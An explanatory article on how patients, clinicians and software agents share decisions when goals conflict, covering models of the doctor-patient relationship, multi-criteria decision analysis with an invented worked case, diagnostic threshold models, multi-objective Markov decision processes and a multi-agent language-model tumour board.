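# How people and software agents decide together when their goals conflict

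## What does it mean for a person and an agent to decide together?

A software agent is a computer program that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal with some independence. Many agents work out of sight, on jobs such as routing parcels. Others take part in choices that belong, at least in part, to a particular person, such as which test to order, which treatment to begin or how to give up smoking. That person usually wants several things that no single option provides, and the doctor, the family and the company behind the agent may each want something different. The study of how people and agents decide together draws on computer science, decision analysis and medical ethics. Medicine supplies many of its examples because doctors and patients were arguing about how to share decisions long before software was involved.

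Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden stated the problem in general form in a group of projects on what they call socially intelligent systems. *Socially Intelligent Systems for Human-Agent Collaboration* describes the fundamental challenge as how autonomous agents can work with people on decisions and set priorities among "potentially conflicting goals, needs, motivations, preferences and choices of actions". Its examples are healthcare professionals who diagnose an illness or select a treatment, people who want to change an unhealthy habit, and workers who must act to reduce a risk. A companion project that ran from February 2018 to March 2022, *Socially Intelligent User Interfaces for Person-Adapted Digital Coaching*, starts from the same problem and lists tools the researchers meant to build, including models of a person's motivation that allow for emotion and uncertainty, interfaces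 that register when a person's goals change, and transparent methods of negotiation between person and agent. A related postdoctoral project describes agents that would maintain a model of someone's capacity, needs, motives, norms and preferences, and would reason together with that person. These are plans, so they show what the researchers thought an agent would need but give no evidence yet that it helps.

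An Umeå thesis, *Breakdown situations in dialogues between humans and socially intelligent agents*, defines socially intelligent agents as software agents that can collaborate with people and help them achieve their goals. This definition is harder to apply when goals conflict.

### Goals, needs, motives, preferences and weights

A goal is a state of affairs that someone wants to bring about or keep, such as living at home. A need is something a person must have in order to do well, whether or not they ask for it. A man with failing kidneys needs someone to check his potassium even if he doesn't know that it matters. A motive is the reason a goal matters to a person. Two patients may both want to stay out of a nursing home, one because she looks after her husband and the other because he dreads losing his privacy. A nursing home that takes couples might satisfy her but wouldn't address his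 concern, so an agent that knows only the goal will miss that solution for her.

A preference is one person's ranking of options or outcomes. A weight is a number that measures how much a goal counts relative to the others in a choice. A ranking gives only the order, so a patient who ranks independence above longer life has not yet indicated whether she would give up a month of life for it or three years. Weights add that information, which makes them harder for people to give.

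In surveys, people often rate several health goals as very important without ranking them. Sathanapally, Chudasama and colleagues (2024), in *Health outcome priorities of people with multiple long-term conditions*, asked 2,454 people in England aged 45 and over to score four goals from 0 to 100: keeping alive, maintaining independence, reducing pain and reducing other symptoms. The median scores ranged from 87 to 98. Respondents were told to rank the goals, but 64% gave two goals the same score or left one blank. Of the 884 who gave a strict ranking, 44% put keeping alive first and 33% put independence first. Doctors also rate several goals highly when they don't have to choose between them. In one survey covered by the systematic review *Priorities of patients with multimorbidity and of clinicians*, 98% of 157 general practitioners named the patient's quality of life as a most important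 factor in deciding whether to stop a medicine, and 96% named life expectancy.

A choice experiment gets round this by making people trade. Hanewinkel, van der Wal-Huisman and colleagues (2025), in *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, asked 333 visitors to a Dutch fair for people over 50 to choose between two imaginary treatments for a life-threatening illness, six times over. The treatments differed in length of life, independence, pain, memory problems and cost to society. The prospect of a nursing home put people off most (a coefficient of −1.19, against staying as independent as possible), followed by severe memory problems (−1.16) and severe pain (−0.82). Living two years instead of six months added 0.46. Oddly, living five years instead of six months added only 0.17, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. This may be partly because the average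 combines two different groups. A statistical search for clusters put about 22% of participants in a group that cared most about living longer and 78% in a group that cared most about independence and lower cost to society. The participants were mostly healthy volunteers imagining an illness, so the exact figures may differ for real patients. Still, it seems safe to conclude that older people differ sharply on this question, so an agent cannot infer from a patient's age how that patient weighs these outcomes.

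### From the doctor's decision to a shared one

Doctors and ethicists have argued for decades over how much of a medical decision belongs to the patient. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) sorts the positions into four ideal types, which are simplified and need not match any real consultation. It illustrates them with a 43-year-old woman, recently divorced and newly back at work, who has a 3.5 cm breast tumour that has not spread to the lymph nodes. On the evidence of the time, removing the lump and irradiating the breast gave the same ten-year survival rate as removing the whole breast, about 80%. Whether chemotherapy would add any benefit was in dispute.

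A paternalistic doctor assumes that doctor and patient share objective standards of what is best, and acts as the patient's guardian. This doctor tells the woman that lumpectomy with radiation is preferable, has already asked the radiation specialist to see her, and urges chemotherapy, arguing that a few months of hardship are worth the possible extra years. An informative doctor assumes that the patient knows her own values and lacks only facts. This doctor gives the woman the survival figures and the 30% to 40% chance that the tumour will return in the breast if she skips radiation, tells her that studies of chemotherapy conflict and that there is a clinical trial, and lets her choose without making a recommendation.

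An interpretive doctor works more like a counsellor and assumes that the patient's values are half-formed and may conflict. After some conversation, this doctor suggests to the woman that she wants to fight the cancer but also wants a healthy self-image and time outside the hospital, and that radiation fits these wishes while months of chemotherapy for a questionable benefit do not. The doctor asks whether that is right and proposes talking again in a few days. A deliberative doctor goes further and argues about which health-related values deserve more weight. This doctor recommends the chemotherapy trial, partly because the care in it is excellent and partly because taking part would help women who fall ill later.

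Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model, though they accept paternalism in an emergency and the informative model at a walk-in clinic. They argue that people are often unsure what they want and also have second-order desires, meaning wishes about which wishes to have. The informative model gives patients a list of facts, which helps with neither. They fault the interpretive model for ruling out persuasion, which most of us expect from a doctor whose patient smokes and has high cholesterol. They also warn that a hurried doctor may impose personal values while claiming to voice the patient's.

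The deliberative model is also open to objection, because doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against the rest of life, and a patient's care would depend on the values of whichever doctor she saw. Emanuel and Emanuel reply that persuading is different from imposing, and that patients already choose doctors partly for their values. The point about choosing applies poorly to software. A patient can leave a cardiologist who favors procedures more than she likes, but she may never learn that the program behind a recommendation favors them too, and the next hospital may use the same program.

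In shared decision-making, a clinician and a patient choose together, with the clinician contributing the evidence and the patient contributing what matters to them. Emanuel and Emanuel were suspicious of the phrase because in the accounts they had read, the doctor supplied facts and the patient supplied values, which seemed to them the informative model under another name. Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, defined the concept more strictly with four conditions: at least the doctor and the patient take part, both share information, both take steps toward a consensus on the preferred treatment, and they agree on the treatment to carry out.

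Two years later, in *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?*, the same researchers explained that the doctor in their shared model also states a preference and gives reasons for it (Charles, Whelan and Gafni, 1999). They contrast this with the view of the physician David Eddy, who thought that doctors should ideally stay out of the decision once the patient has accurate information, and that two women who choose differently can both be correct. The disagreement is over whether a doctor has any legitimate stake in the choice. The same question arises for an agent, which could just lay out the options or also recommend one. Charles and colleagues expect real consultations to mix the models and shift between them, for example when a patient gains enough confidence along the way to decide alone.

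*Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) turned the principles into three steps for an ordinary consultation. In choice talk, the clinician makes sure the patient knows there is more than one reasonable option. In option talk, they go through the options in detail, often with a decision aid (a leaflet, website or video that lays out benefits and harms). In decision talk, the clinician helps the patient work out what matters most and decide. The patient's preferences should develop during these steps, since someone who has just heard of an option can hardly have an informed view of it. A 2017 revision, described in *From consultation to choice*, replaced choice talk with team talk, in which the clinician invites the patient to work as partners.

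Elwyn and colleagues recognise that patients may feel abandoned if they are given all the responsibility, which is the opposite danger from paternalism. To support sharing decisions, they cite 86 randomised trials in which patients gained knowledge, felt more confident in their decisions, took a more active part and, in many situations, chose more conservative treatment. Those trials tested decision aids, so they are better evidence for informing patients well than for the three-step conversation as a whole.

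Medical ethics often frames the same tension through four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard. *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments* describes them in clinical terms. Autonomy requires the clinician to act in line with the patient's expressed preferences, beneficence to act in the patient's best interests, nonmaleficence to do no harm, and justice to be fair to the wider population of patients. The principles have no fixed ranking, as *Principlism and contemporary ethical considerations for providers of transgender health care* explains, and clinicians must weigh them afresh for each question. A treatment that adds a year of life but requires moving to a nursing home may look like a benefit or a harm, depending on how much the patient values the extra year and minds living in a nursing home.

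### Facts, weights and authority

Charles and colleagues divide treatment decision-making into exchanging information, discussing preferences, and choosing a treatment. The parties can disagree at any of these stages, and the remedy depends on the stage.

Some disagreements are about facts, chiefly what a treatment will do. In the breast cancer case, individual studies had found that chemotherapy did not improve overall survival for women with clear lymph nodes, while a review of all the studies together had found some improvement. More evidence, or a better reading of the existing evidence, can in principle settle such disagreements.

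People who accept the same facts may still disagree about how much weight to give each goal. Shahar (2021), in *The Ethical Implications of Shared Medical Decision Making*, recalls research on cancer of the larynx in which a significant minority would have preferred radiation to surgery to keep their speech, even if it meant slightly lower five-year survival. No trial could show that this preference was mistaken. Elicitation (finding out a person's goals, preferences or weights by asking or by observing choices) helps here, as do conversation and, on the deliberative view, some argument.

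A disagreement about authority is about who decides. The parties need a rule or an agreement to resolve it, because neither new data nor a careful interview will. The law on informed consent supplies part of the rule, though an emergency can suspend it. Charles and colleagues observe that even a paternalistic arrangement might count as a kind of partnership if the doctor and patient had discussed the alternatives and the patient had chosen to let the doctor decide. They add that a doctor who begins paternalistically is unlikely to start that discussion.

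It is easy to mistake the source of a disagreement. *Patient centred diagnosis* (Berger, Brito and colleagues, 2017) describes a 53-year-old man who has had back pain for a week after lifting furniture and asks for an MRI scan. His doctor explains that a scan is more likely to produce a false alarm than to find anything important, but he remains distressed. He seems either to have missed the facts or to put an unusually high weight on reassurance. When the doctor asks about his fears, he reveals that a sibling has just learned of a kidney cancer that first caused back pain. An agent that had only repeated the statistics on false alarms would have been accurate but of little use, because it would not have learned this. Now that the doctor knows, a urine test, with a kidney scan if it shows traces of blood, may be a better plan than either the back scan or a flat refusal.

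Berger and colleagues argue that diagnosis leaves more room for such trouble than treatment does. The condition is still unclear, figures for benefit and harm are scarcer, and patients differ in how they weigh a missed disease against a false alarm. They may also have only a gut feeling to go on. But values matter more in some diagnostic decisions than in others. Suppose a 75-year-old man has headaches and jaw pain that point to giant cell arteritis, a treatable disease that can blind him. The blood test is cheap and nearly free of risk, so hardly any set of values would give him a reason to refuse it. A 25-year-old woman whose father has Huntington's disease, an untreatable inherited illness, may reasonably decide not to find out whether she carries the gene. Her decision is preference-sensitive, meaning that she has several medically reasonable options and the best one depends on what she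 values. An agent most needs to establish whose values it is using in decisions of this kind.

### Whose goals does an agent carry?

Shahar proposes adding a computer to the consultation as a third party. He argues that doctors and patients misjudge probabilities, that the wording of a question shifts the preferences people state, and that nobody can combine many probabilities and preferences correctly in their head. In his scheme, the patient contributes preferences, the doctor contributes medical knowledge, and the computer combines them. The doctor still identifies the options, checks the patient's stated preferences, explains the result, and varies the inputs to see whether the recommendation holds. Shahar restricts the scheme to non-emergency decisions with more than one option, enough time, some knowledge of how likely each outcome is, and preferences that someone can elicit and that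 might change the choice. Those conditions exclude a good deal of diagnosis as Berger and colleagues describe it. They also require fairly definite values, and Emanuel and Emanuel doubted that patients arrive with these.

Shahar calls the computer an objective assistant. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, gives a reason to doubt that it is objective. Her example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Any ranking of treatments presupposes some view of what makes one outcome better than another. If that view is fixed and hidden inside the system, McDougall argues, medicine risks a return to paternalism. Doctor and patient remain free to reject a recommendation, but that freedom helps them only if they realise that the ranking rests on values as well as evidence. McDougall would keep such systems in the clinic but make them "value-flexible", able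 to respond to the individual patient's goals and to help doctor and patient discuss those goals.

An agent has goals of its own in a limited sense. Its design and instructions lead it to favour some outcomes over others, whether or not the patient shares those preferences. This requires no desires or feelings. The developer sets some of these goals by choosing what the system counts as a good result, such as survival at five years. The operator, such as a hospital or an insurer, may care about cost or length of stay and can add goals through settings and instructions. Clinical guidelines add more. Hanewinkel and colleagues point out that guidelines rest on clinical trials and often focus on survival or life expectancy, so an agent that follows them faithfully may give heavy weight to longer life, even though nobody chose that weight with this patient in mind. Training can also lead a language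 model to favour more or less aggressive treatment without anyone intending it.

Some of these goals are respectable. Justice can require attention to cost, and the Dutch participants themselves were somewhat less willing to pick treatments that were expensive for society. But the goals become a problem when the patient does not know about them. Emanuel and Emanuel mention an instrumental model, in which the doctor pursues some aim independent of the patient, and treat it as an aberration, citing the Tuskegee syphilis experiment as an example. An insurer's savings target is far less grave, but it resembles the instrumental model in that it can steer a patient's care for reasons unrelated to the patient's own values.

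### An invented case

Suppose an older patient has a serious illness and three medically reasonable options: intensive treatment, moderate treatment, and watchful waiting, which means regular check-ups and no treatment unless the illness advances. Three goals matter: longer life, independence, and a low burden of treatment. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Longer life | Independence | Low burden |
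|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive treatment | 90 | 30 | 20 |
| Moderate treatment | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| Watchful waiting | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Patient's weights | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Doctor's weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is always better, so a score of 100 for low burden means that the option puts almost no burden on the patient. Each person's weights add up to 1. The patient cares most about independence and the doctor most about longer life. They agree on the scores but disagree about the weights, and the table doesn't show which of them has the authority to decide. The weights matter because no option scores best on every goal. Decision analysis covers how to combine them with the scores.

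The case is simpler than most consultations. It gives single scores where a real doctor would have a range of possible outcomes, and it gives the patient exact weights, although most of the people Sathanapally and colleagues surveyed did not provide even a strict ranking. It also assumes that weighing options is the right way to decide. *Shared Decision Making Process Measures and Patient Problems* (Hartasanchez, Grande and colleagues, 2021) uses a framework in which the method depends on the patient's problem, and weighing is only one of four modes, alongside negotiating, problem-solving and developing insight. According to *Beyond involvement*, a table of pros and cons may even be cruel to some families who face the end of a relative's life support, and a conversation about how the relative's life should end may serve them better.

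For the patient in the table, weighing is at least a sensible place to start, and an agent could help with it. But suppose the agent's developer had built in the doctor's weights as a default, and the screen showed only a ranked list of treatments. The patient could read the whole list without learning that any weights were used to rank the treatments.

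## How can conflicting goals be weighed in one choice?

People usually combine scores with weights through multi-criteria decision analysis. They score every option on several goals, weight the goals and add up the weighted scores. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* divides the work into eight steps. The people deciding define the problem, choose the criteria (here, the goals), measure how each option performs, convert the measurements into scores, weight the criteria, calculate a total for each option, check how far uncertainty could change the answer, and report the findings.

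People make judgements before they calculate anything, starting with which goals to list. If nobody lists a low burden of treatment, months of hospital visits don't affect the result. Scoring the options also takes judgement. *Estimating the value of medical treatments to patients* defines a performance score as the experts' assessment of how well an option does on a criterion, so a score of 90 for longer life reflects their view of how good the extra months are.

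Drug regulators are among the main users of multi-criteria decision analysis. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities* describes a European project, IMI-PROTECT, whose participants could choose any framework for weighing the benefits and risks of medicines and used this method for all six drugs they modelled. The method also works for one person at a time. *The development and feasibility of a personal health-optimization system* describes software for people with bipolar disorder that combines the method with shared decision-making.

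### The totals in the invented case

An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its goal. With the patient's weights, the total for intensive treatment is 0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 39.

| | Total with patient's weights | Total with doctor's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive treatment | 39 | 65 |
| Moderate treatment | 62.5 | 61.5 |
| Watchful waiting | 74 | 46 |

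Watchful waiting ranks first with the patient's weights, and intensive treatment ranks first with the doctor's. Both columns use the same scores, so the disagreement comes entirely from the weights.

The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between two goals. The patient's weights imply that she would give up 2.5 points of longer life for one more point of independence (0.5 divided by 0.2). The doctor would give up only half a point. These rates are meaningful only if everyone knows what the ends of each scale stand for. Suppose that 100 on longer life means five extra years, and someone changes it to mean ten. Every score for longer life halves, so its weight must double relative to the others to preserve the patient's trade-offs. If an agent asks how important longer life is without saying how many extra years are at stake, it can't use the answer properly.

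It also helps to know how wrong the weights could be before the best choice changes. If the weights shift gradually from the patient's to the doctor's, watchful waiting stays ahead for about the first 43% of the way, moderate treatment leads until about 87%, and intensive treatment leads after that. At the midpoint, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the totals are 52 for intensive treatment, 62 for moderate treatment and 60 for watchful waiting. The patient could misjudge her weights a fair amount and still be right to choose watchful waiting.

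The scores are also uncertain. *A multi-stakeholder multicriteria decision analysis for implantable medical devices assessment in China* compared two surgical staplers, whose total scores had 95% confidence intervals of 83.1% to 89.9% and 80.9% to 87.5%. These intervals overlap so much that simply ranking one stapler above the other would suggest more certainty than the data support.

Real weights may differ less than the invented ones, at least when averaged over groups. *Evaluating an integrated care pathway for frail elderly patients in Norway* used a choice experiment to obtain weights from patients, partners, professionals, payers and policy makers. All five groups put the most weight on enjoyment of life, between 0.243 and 0.273. Patients gave physical functioning 0.178, while professionals gave it 0.124. Cost came last for every group except the payers, who put person-centred care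 even lower. These gaps are modest, but group averages can hide large differences between individuals, as they did among the Dutch fairgoers, so the average patient's weights may not fit a particular patient.

### Which options can an agent rule out?

An agent can sometimes discard an option without knowing anyone's weights. One option Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. As long as every weight is above zero, the dominated option always has the lower weighted total.

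Each option in the case is better than each of the others on at least one goal, so the patient has to give something up whichever she picks. Intensive treatment scores best on longer life, and watchful waiting scores best on independence and low burden. Moderate treatment scores better than intensive treatment on independence and burden, and better than watchful waiting on longer life.

Weighted totals can eliminate an option that no other option dominates. Suppose the moderate treatment scored 50 on all three goals. It would still beat each of the other two options on at least one goal, but it could never have the highest total. Its total would be 50 whatever the weights, while the other two options' scores average 55, 55 and 60 on the three goals, so at least one of them must always total 55 or more. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven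 Decision Support*, object to this feature of weighted sums because two extreme treatments can eliminate a moderate one that some patients would want.

A weighted sum can't represent some preferences that a patient might reasonably have. Whatever its weights, it counts a rise from 20 to 30 on independence the same as a rise from 80 to 90, but a patient who dreads losing nearly all independence may care far more about the first change.

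One mathematical answer is to toss a coin between intensive treatment and watchful waiting. This yields 55, 55 and 60 on average, which is better than 50 on everything. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) notes that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. It also explains why averages can mislead here. If someone benefits from the average over many runs, as a wind farm's owner might, it makes sense to average the outcomes first and then judge how good that average is. A patient lives through only one outcome, so the agent should judge how good each possible outcome would be for her and then average those judgements.

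Rejecting even truly dominated options can be too strict in practice. In an example from Lizotte and Laber, one treatment scores 4.9 on each of two goals and another scores 4.6 on each. The second is dominated, but the gap may be too small to matter, and the patient may be allergic to the first. Rejecting a dominated option is safe only if the list of goals is complete and the differences are large enough to notice.

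### Rules that limit what can be traded

In a weighted sum, a high score on one goal can make up for a very low score on another. With the doctor's weights, intensive treatment has the highest total even though it scores 30 for independence. Other rules prevent some of these trade-offs.

A minimum threshold excludes any option that scores too low on a particular goal. If the patient won't accept an independence score below 60, intensive treatment is excluded, and moderate treatment beats the remaining option by 61.5 to 46 under the doctor's weights. A threshold is defensible when it marks a real change, such as a dose becoming toxic or a patient no longer being able to live alone. It is harder to defend when someone has just picked a round number, because an option scoring 59 is excluded even though it is barely worse than one scoring 61. Thresholds can also exclude every option. If the patient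 requires at least 70 for independence and 50 for longer life, none of the three treatments qualifies, and she has to trade one goal against the other by relaxing a requirement.

Strict priority goes further by ranking the goals and using the second only to break ties on the first. If longer life comes first, the rule picks intensive treatment, but it would instead pick a treatment that scored 91 for longer life and zero for everything else. Few people want that, but the rule fits some commitments well. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood transfusions may mean that no gain in survival would change the answer. An agent that gave the refusal a large weight would misrepresent it, because a big enough benefit could outweigh any finite weight. Strict priority is also more workable when the first goal has only a few levels, so that ties are common. Computer scientists call the rule lexicographic,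 after the order of words in a dictionary, and *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) applies it to decisions that unfold over time.

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without knowing which weights are right. An option's regret is the gap between its total and the best total available under the same weights. Suppose an agent has a new patient and knows only that her weights match one of the two rows in the invented case. If she has the first patient's weights, the regret is 35 points for intensive treatment, 11.5 for moderate treatment and 0 for watchful waiting. If she has the doctor's weights, the regrets are 0, 3.5 and 19, in the same order. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is moderate treatment at 11.5.

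Minimax regret is sensible when a mistake would be hard to undo and there is no good basis for putting a probability on each set of weights. When there is such a basis, the rule ignores it. If the agent were 95% sure that the new patient had the first patient's weights, watchful waiting would have an expected total of 72.6 against about 62.5 for moderate treatment, but the rule would still select moderate treatment. Oddly, adding an option that the rule doesn't select can also change its choice. If a fourth option scored 9 for longer life and 100 for the other two goals, the worst regrets would be 19.3 for moderate treatment, 19 for watchful waiting and 19.6 for the new option, so the rule would switch to watchful waiting. The rule also gives no reason to override a patient whose weights are known, because a doctor's different opinion doesn't make those weights uncertain.

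### Can every goal go on one scale?

Some people would reject the table altogether. A patient might feel that her privacy and her remaining months are different kinds of goods, and that no number of points for one equals a point for the other. Hayes and colleagues similarly argue that many people may find it unacceptable for software to combine ethical and economic considerations into one total.

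The standard reply is that she must choose anyway. If she picks the nursing home and the extra year, she gives up some privacy for some time, and the weights only record a trade she would have made without them. It seems right that she must choose, but one choice doesn't show that she would trade privacy for time at the same rate in her next choice.

A well-known test also supports the objector. Suppose that the patient can't decide between intensive treatment and watchful waiting. If the two were exactly equal on a single scale, one extra week of life with intensive treatment should decide it. She may well remain undecided, which suggests that the options weren't equal and that there may be no precise scale for comparing them. A defender of weights can answer that she has weights but knows them only roughly.

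These two explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside, and the difference may not matter much for the design of an agent. Either way, the agent shouldn't force a single ranking. It can show which options win over which range of weights, or list the options that no other option dominates and describe each one goal by goal. Some preferences may not need numbers at all. *DITURIA*, a framework for coordinating the decisions of several agents, is inspired by a medical example and combines qualitative preferences over final outcomes with numerical utility functions. The objection is strongest when someone presents a total as a verdict, and weaker when doctor and patient use the totals to find out where they disagree.

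### Preferences inside a diagnosis

So far the patient has known what illness she has. Often the doctor knows only the probability that she has an illness, and must decide whether it is high enough to justify treatment. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how to decide this in 1975, in what doctors call the threshold model.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has it, compared with leaving that person untreated, and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment then gains *B* with probability *p* and costs *H* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worthwhile on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to

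*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

A retired bookkeeper and a working violinist might each have a 30% chance of having a disease whose treatment sometimes leaves a lasting tremor in the hands. Both put the benefit of treating the disease at 80. The bookkeeper puts the harm of needless treatment at 20, so his threshold for treatment is 20/(20 + 80), or 0.20, and he should take the drug. The violinist puts the harm at 60, which raises her threshold to 60/(60 + 80), or about 0.43, so she should not take it. Their doctor could correctly give both the same probability of disease and still need to advise them differently.

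That holds when no further test is available. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added two thresholds for cases where a test is available. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and let the result decide.

A patient's preferences change both of these thresholds. Suppose a test carries no risk, detects 90% of people who have the disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. The test is worth doing when the probability of disease is between about 3% and 69% for the bookkeeper, and between about 8% and 87% for the violinist. At 30%, both should have the test. At 75%, the bookkeeper should start treatment at once, but the violinist should be tested first because she has more to lose from a needless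 prescription. An agent that orders tests therefore relies on somebody's values even if it never recommends a treatment.

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) note that the original model did not explicitly account for the decision-maker's values. They add a number for how bad the patient considers the treatment's harm relative to the disease's. Their example is people who have had a blood clot and must decide whether to keep taking an anticoagulant. In the trial they use, clots recurred in 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of about 81%. By their figures, the drug also raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points.

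If a patient thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot exceeds 4.8% divided by 0.812, or 5.9%. Most patients in the studies that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite considered a bleed about three-quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. So whether a patient with a 3% risk of another clot should take the drug depends on the patient's values as well as the evidence. Djulbegovic and colleagues also argue that this range of thresholds fits current guidelines, but the comparison is loose because the guidelines classify patients by five-year risk and the trial lasted 6 to 12 months.

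Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same event twice, a mistake that anyone building the formula into software could make. With the same trial figures, the classic model gives a treatment threshold of 83% probability of disease, which no doctor would follow. A recurrent clot is both the disease to be diagnosed and the outcome the drug prevents, so it enters the model once as a probability and again as a harm. They avoid this by treating the patient's tendency to clot as certain and asking how high the risk of recurrence must be to justify treatment.

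Doctors may not follow the model in either form. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite some evidence that the points at which physicians act fit theories involving regret better than they fit expected utility. Whether an agent should copy or correct this behavior depends partly on whether the patient shares the regret.

### Treatment in stages

Many treatments involve a series of choices, and what a patient learns from the first drug affects the choice of the second. A Markov decision process models such a series mathematically. It consists of the states a patient can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward, which is a number for how good each step is. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and its value is the expected total reward from following it.

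In a multi-objective Markov decision process, the reward is a list with one number for each goal. A policy's value is also a list, such as one figure for symptom relief and another for side effects, so there may be no single best policy. Developers often avoid this problem by combining the goals into one reward at the start, then adjusting the numbers until the system's behaviour looks acceptable.

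Hayes and colleagues criticise that practice on several grounds. The developer tries only a few of the possible rewards and may miss much better policies. Engineers have to guess the preferences of the people who should be deciding. The system's decisions are also harder to explain. In their example, a household robot smashes a vase, and a system with one combined reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate goals, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then dispute either the estimate or the priority. Finally, a system trained on one fixed mixture of goals needs retraining whenever people change their minds.

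One recommended approach is to start from what is known about the user's preferences and compute a set of policies that covers whatever remains unknown. In the "decision support scenario", the user then looks over the set and picks one. This works if the set is small. If it is large, the system has to ask the user questions to narrow it down.

Lizotte and Laber tried this kind of approach on data from CATIE, an 18-month American trial of antipsychotic drugs with 1,460 schizophrenia patients. The trial first assigned most patients at random to one of five drugs. Those who stopped because the drug didn't work or caused side effects could move to a second phase and a new drug. Weight gain is a serious side effect of several of these drugs, so Lizotte and Laber scored outcomes on two goals, fewer psychotic symptoms and lower body mass index. Their algorithm works backwards from the second phase,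 estimating the results of each drug for each kind of patient and keeping the acceptable ones. It then evaluates each first drug in combination with the second-phase policies that might follow it.

The earlier method used for comparison assumed that a patient's weights stay the same throughout. It left each patient an average of 2.26 of the five first-phase drugs. For much of the patient population, it left only olanzapine and ziprasidone. Olanzapine did better on symptoms and ziprasidone on body weight, so together they eliminated the moderate drugs, just as the two extreme options eliminated moderate treatment when it scored 50. Removing only Pareto-dominated options and letting preferences change between phases left an average of 4.14 drugs.

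Lizotte and Laber also tried to account for a doctor's sense that small differences don't matter. Under their rule of practical domination, one drug rules out another if it is clearly better on some goal and the other isn't clearly better on any. But drug A can rule out B, and B can rule out C, even though A does not rule out C, so whether C appears on the list depends on whether B is there. So they used a stricter version to remove drugs, and the original rule only to warn that a drug gave up a lot on one goal for a trivial gain on the other. With the flagged drugs removed as well, 4.30 drugs were left on average. When they kept only drugs that remained good choices under every acceptable policy that could follow, the average fell to 2.56.

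Lizotte and Laber argue that when two methods are both acceptable, the one that leaves more choice is better. This is questionable, because a list that keeps more than four drugs out of five may not help a patient who can't rank her goals. The longer list is useful mainly if it comes with the expected results for each drug, as Lizotte and Laber intend. They counted options and showed that the computation was feasible. They did not test whether patients or doctors chose better with the list, and their dominance rules did not yet allow for statistical uncertainty in the estimates.

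### A cancer board made of software

A more recent system instead returns a single recommendation. In many hospitals, specialists from several fields meet as a tumour board to discuss each cancer patient's treatment. *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a board with seven language-model agents. They play an oncologist, a radiologist, a nurse, a nutritionist, a psychologist, a rehabilitation therapist and a patient advocate. Each agent scores seven options, from surgery to watchful waiting, on a scale from −1 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

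Han and colleagues define the best treatment as the one with the highest value of

0.4 × consensus + 0.4 × clinical fit + 0.2 × evidence quality.

This resembles multi-criteria decision analysis, with agreement among the agents, medical appropriateness and the strength of the research as the criteria. But none of these is a goal of the patient's, so a patient who cared most about independence would have no way to give it weight.

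The patient's values enter the scoring through the patient advocate agent. Half of its score for a treatment depends on how well the treatment fits those values, and the rest on ethics and access to treatment. If all seven agents counted equally, the patient's stated values would make up about 7% of the board's opinion. Some other agents consider things patients care about, such as coping or mobility, but the designers chose the weights. The oncologist's formula, for instance, puts 0.6 on efficacy, 0.3 on survival and 0.1 on low toxicity.

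Other parts of the design could reduce the advocate's influence further. The system multiplies each agent's scores by its confidence, then lowers them for each concern the agent has recorded. An agent with three concerns keeps about 42% of the influence it would have had with none, so raising objections to a treatment reduces an agent's influence. After each round, the system measures agreement with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). If *W* is 0.7 or lower, the system prompts the agents furthest from the group average to reconsider, for up to three rounds. When a patient has unusual priorities, the agent furthest from the average may well be the one that represents her.

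Han and colleagues model the discussion as a Markov decision process and train the system to manage it. The reward goes up with growing agreement, stable opinions and clinical quality, and down with disagreement. Here too, the reward has no separate term for the patient's goals.

It isn't clear that the published formula picks the treatment. The algorithm in the same paper adds up the agents' adjusted scores and takes the treatment with the highest sum, without using the formula's weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Kendall's *W* measures agreement over the whole list of treatments, so it has the same value for each one and can't help choose between them.

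Han and colleagues report that the system averaged 87.5% accuracy on five medical benchmarks, against 83.8% for the best competing system, and that twelve experts who assessed it on 50 real cases rated its recommendations 8.9 out of 10. The results call for some caution, because the paper also reports that 87.5% of the experts found the consensus process realistic, which would be 10.5 of the twelve. The benchmarks are also a poor test of decisions that depend on patients' preferences, because they mostly have answer keys, which cannot include what a particular patient would give up to stay at home. Ethical dilemmas such as end-of-life care, where Han and colleagues note that patients' values vary strongly, made up 19.6% of the cases in which the agents failed to agree. They recommend human oversight for these dilemmas.

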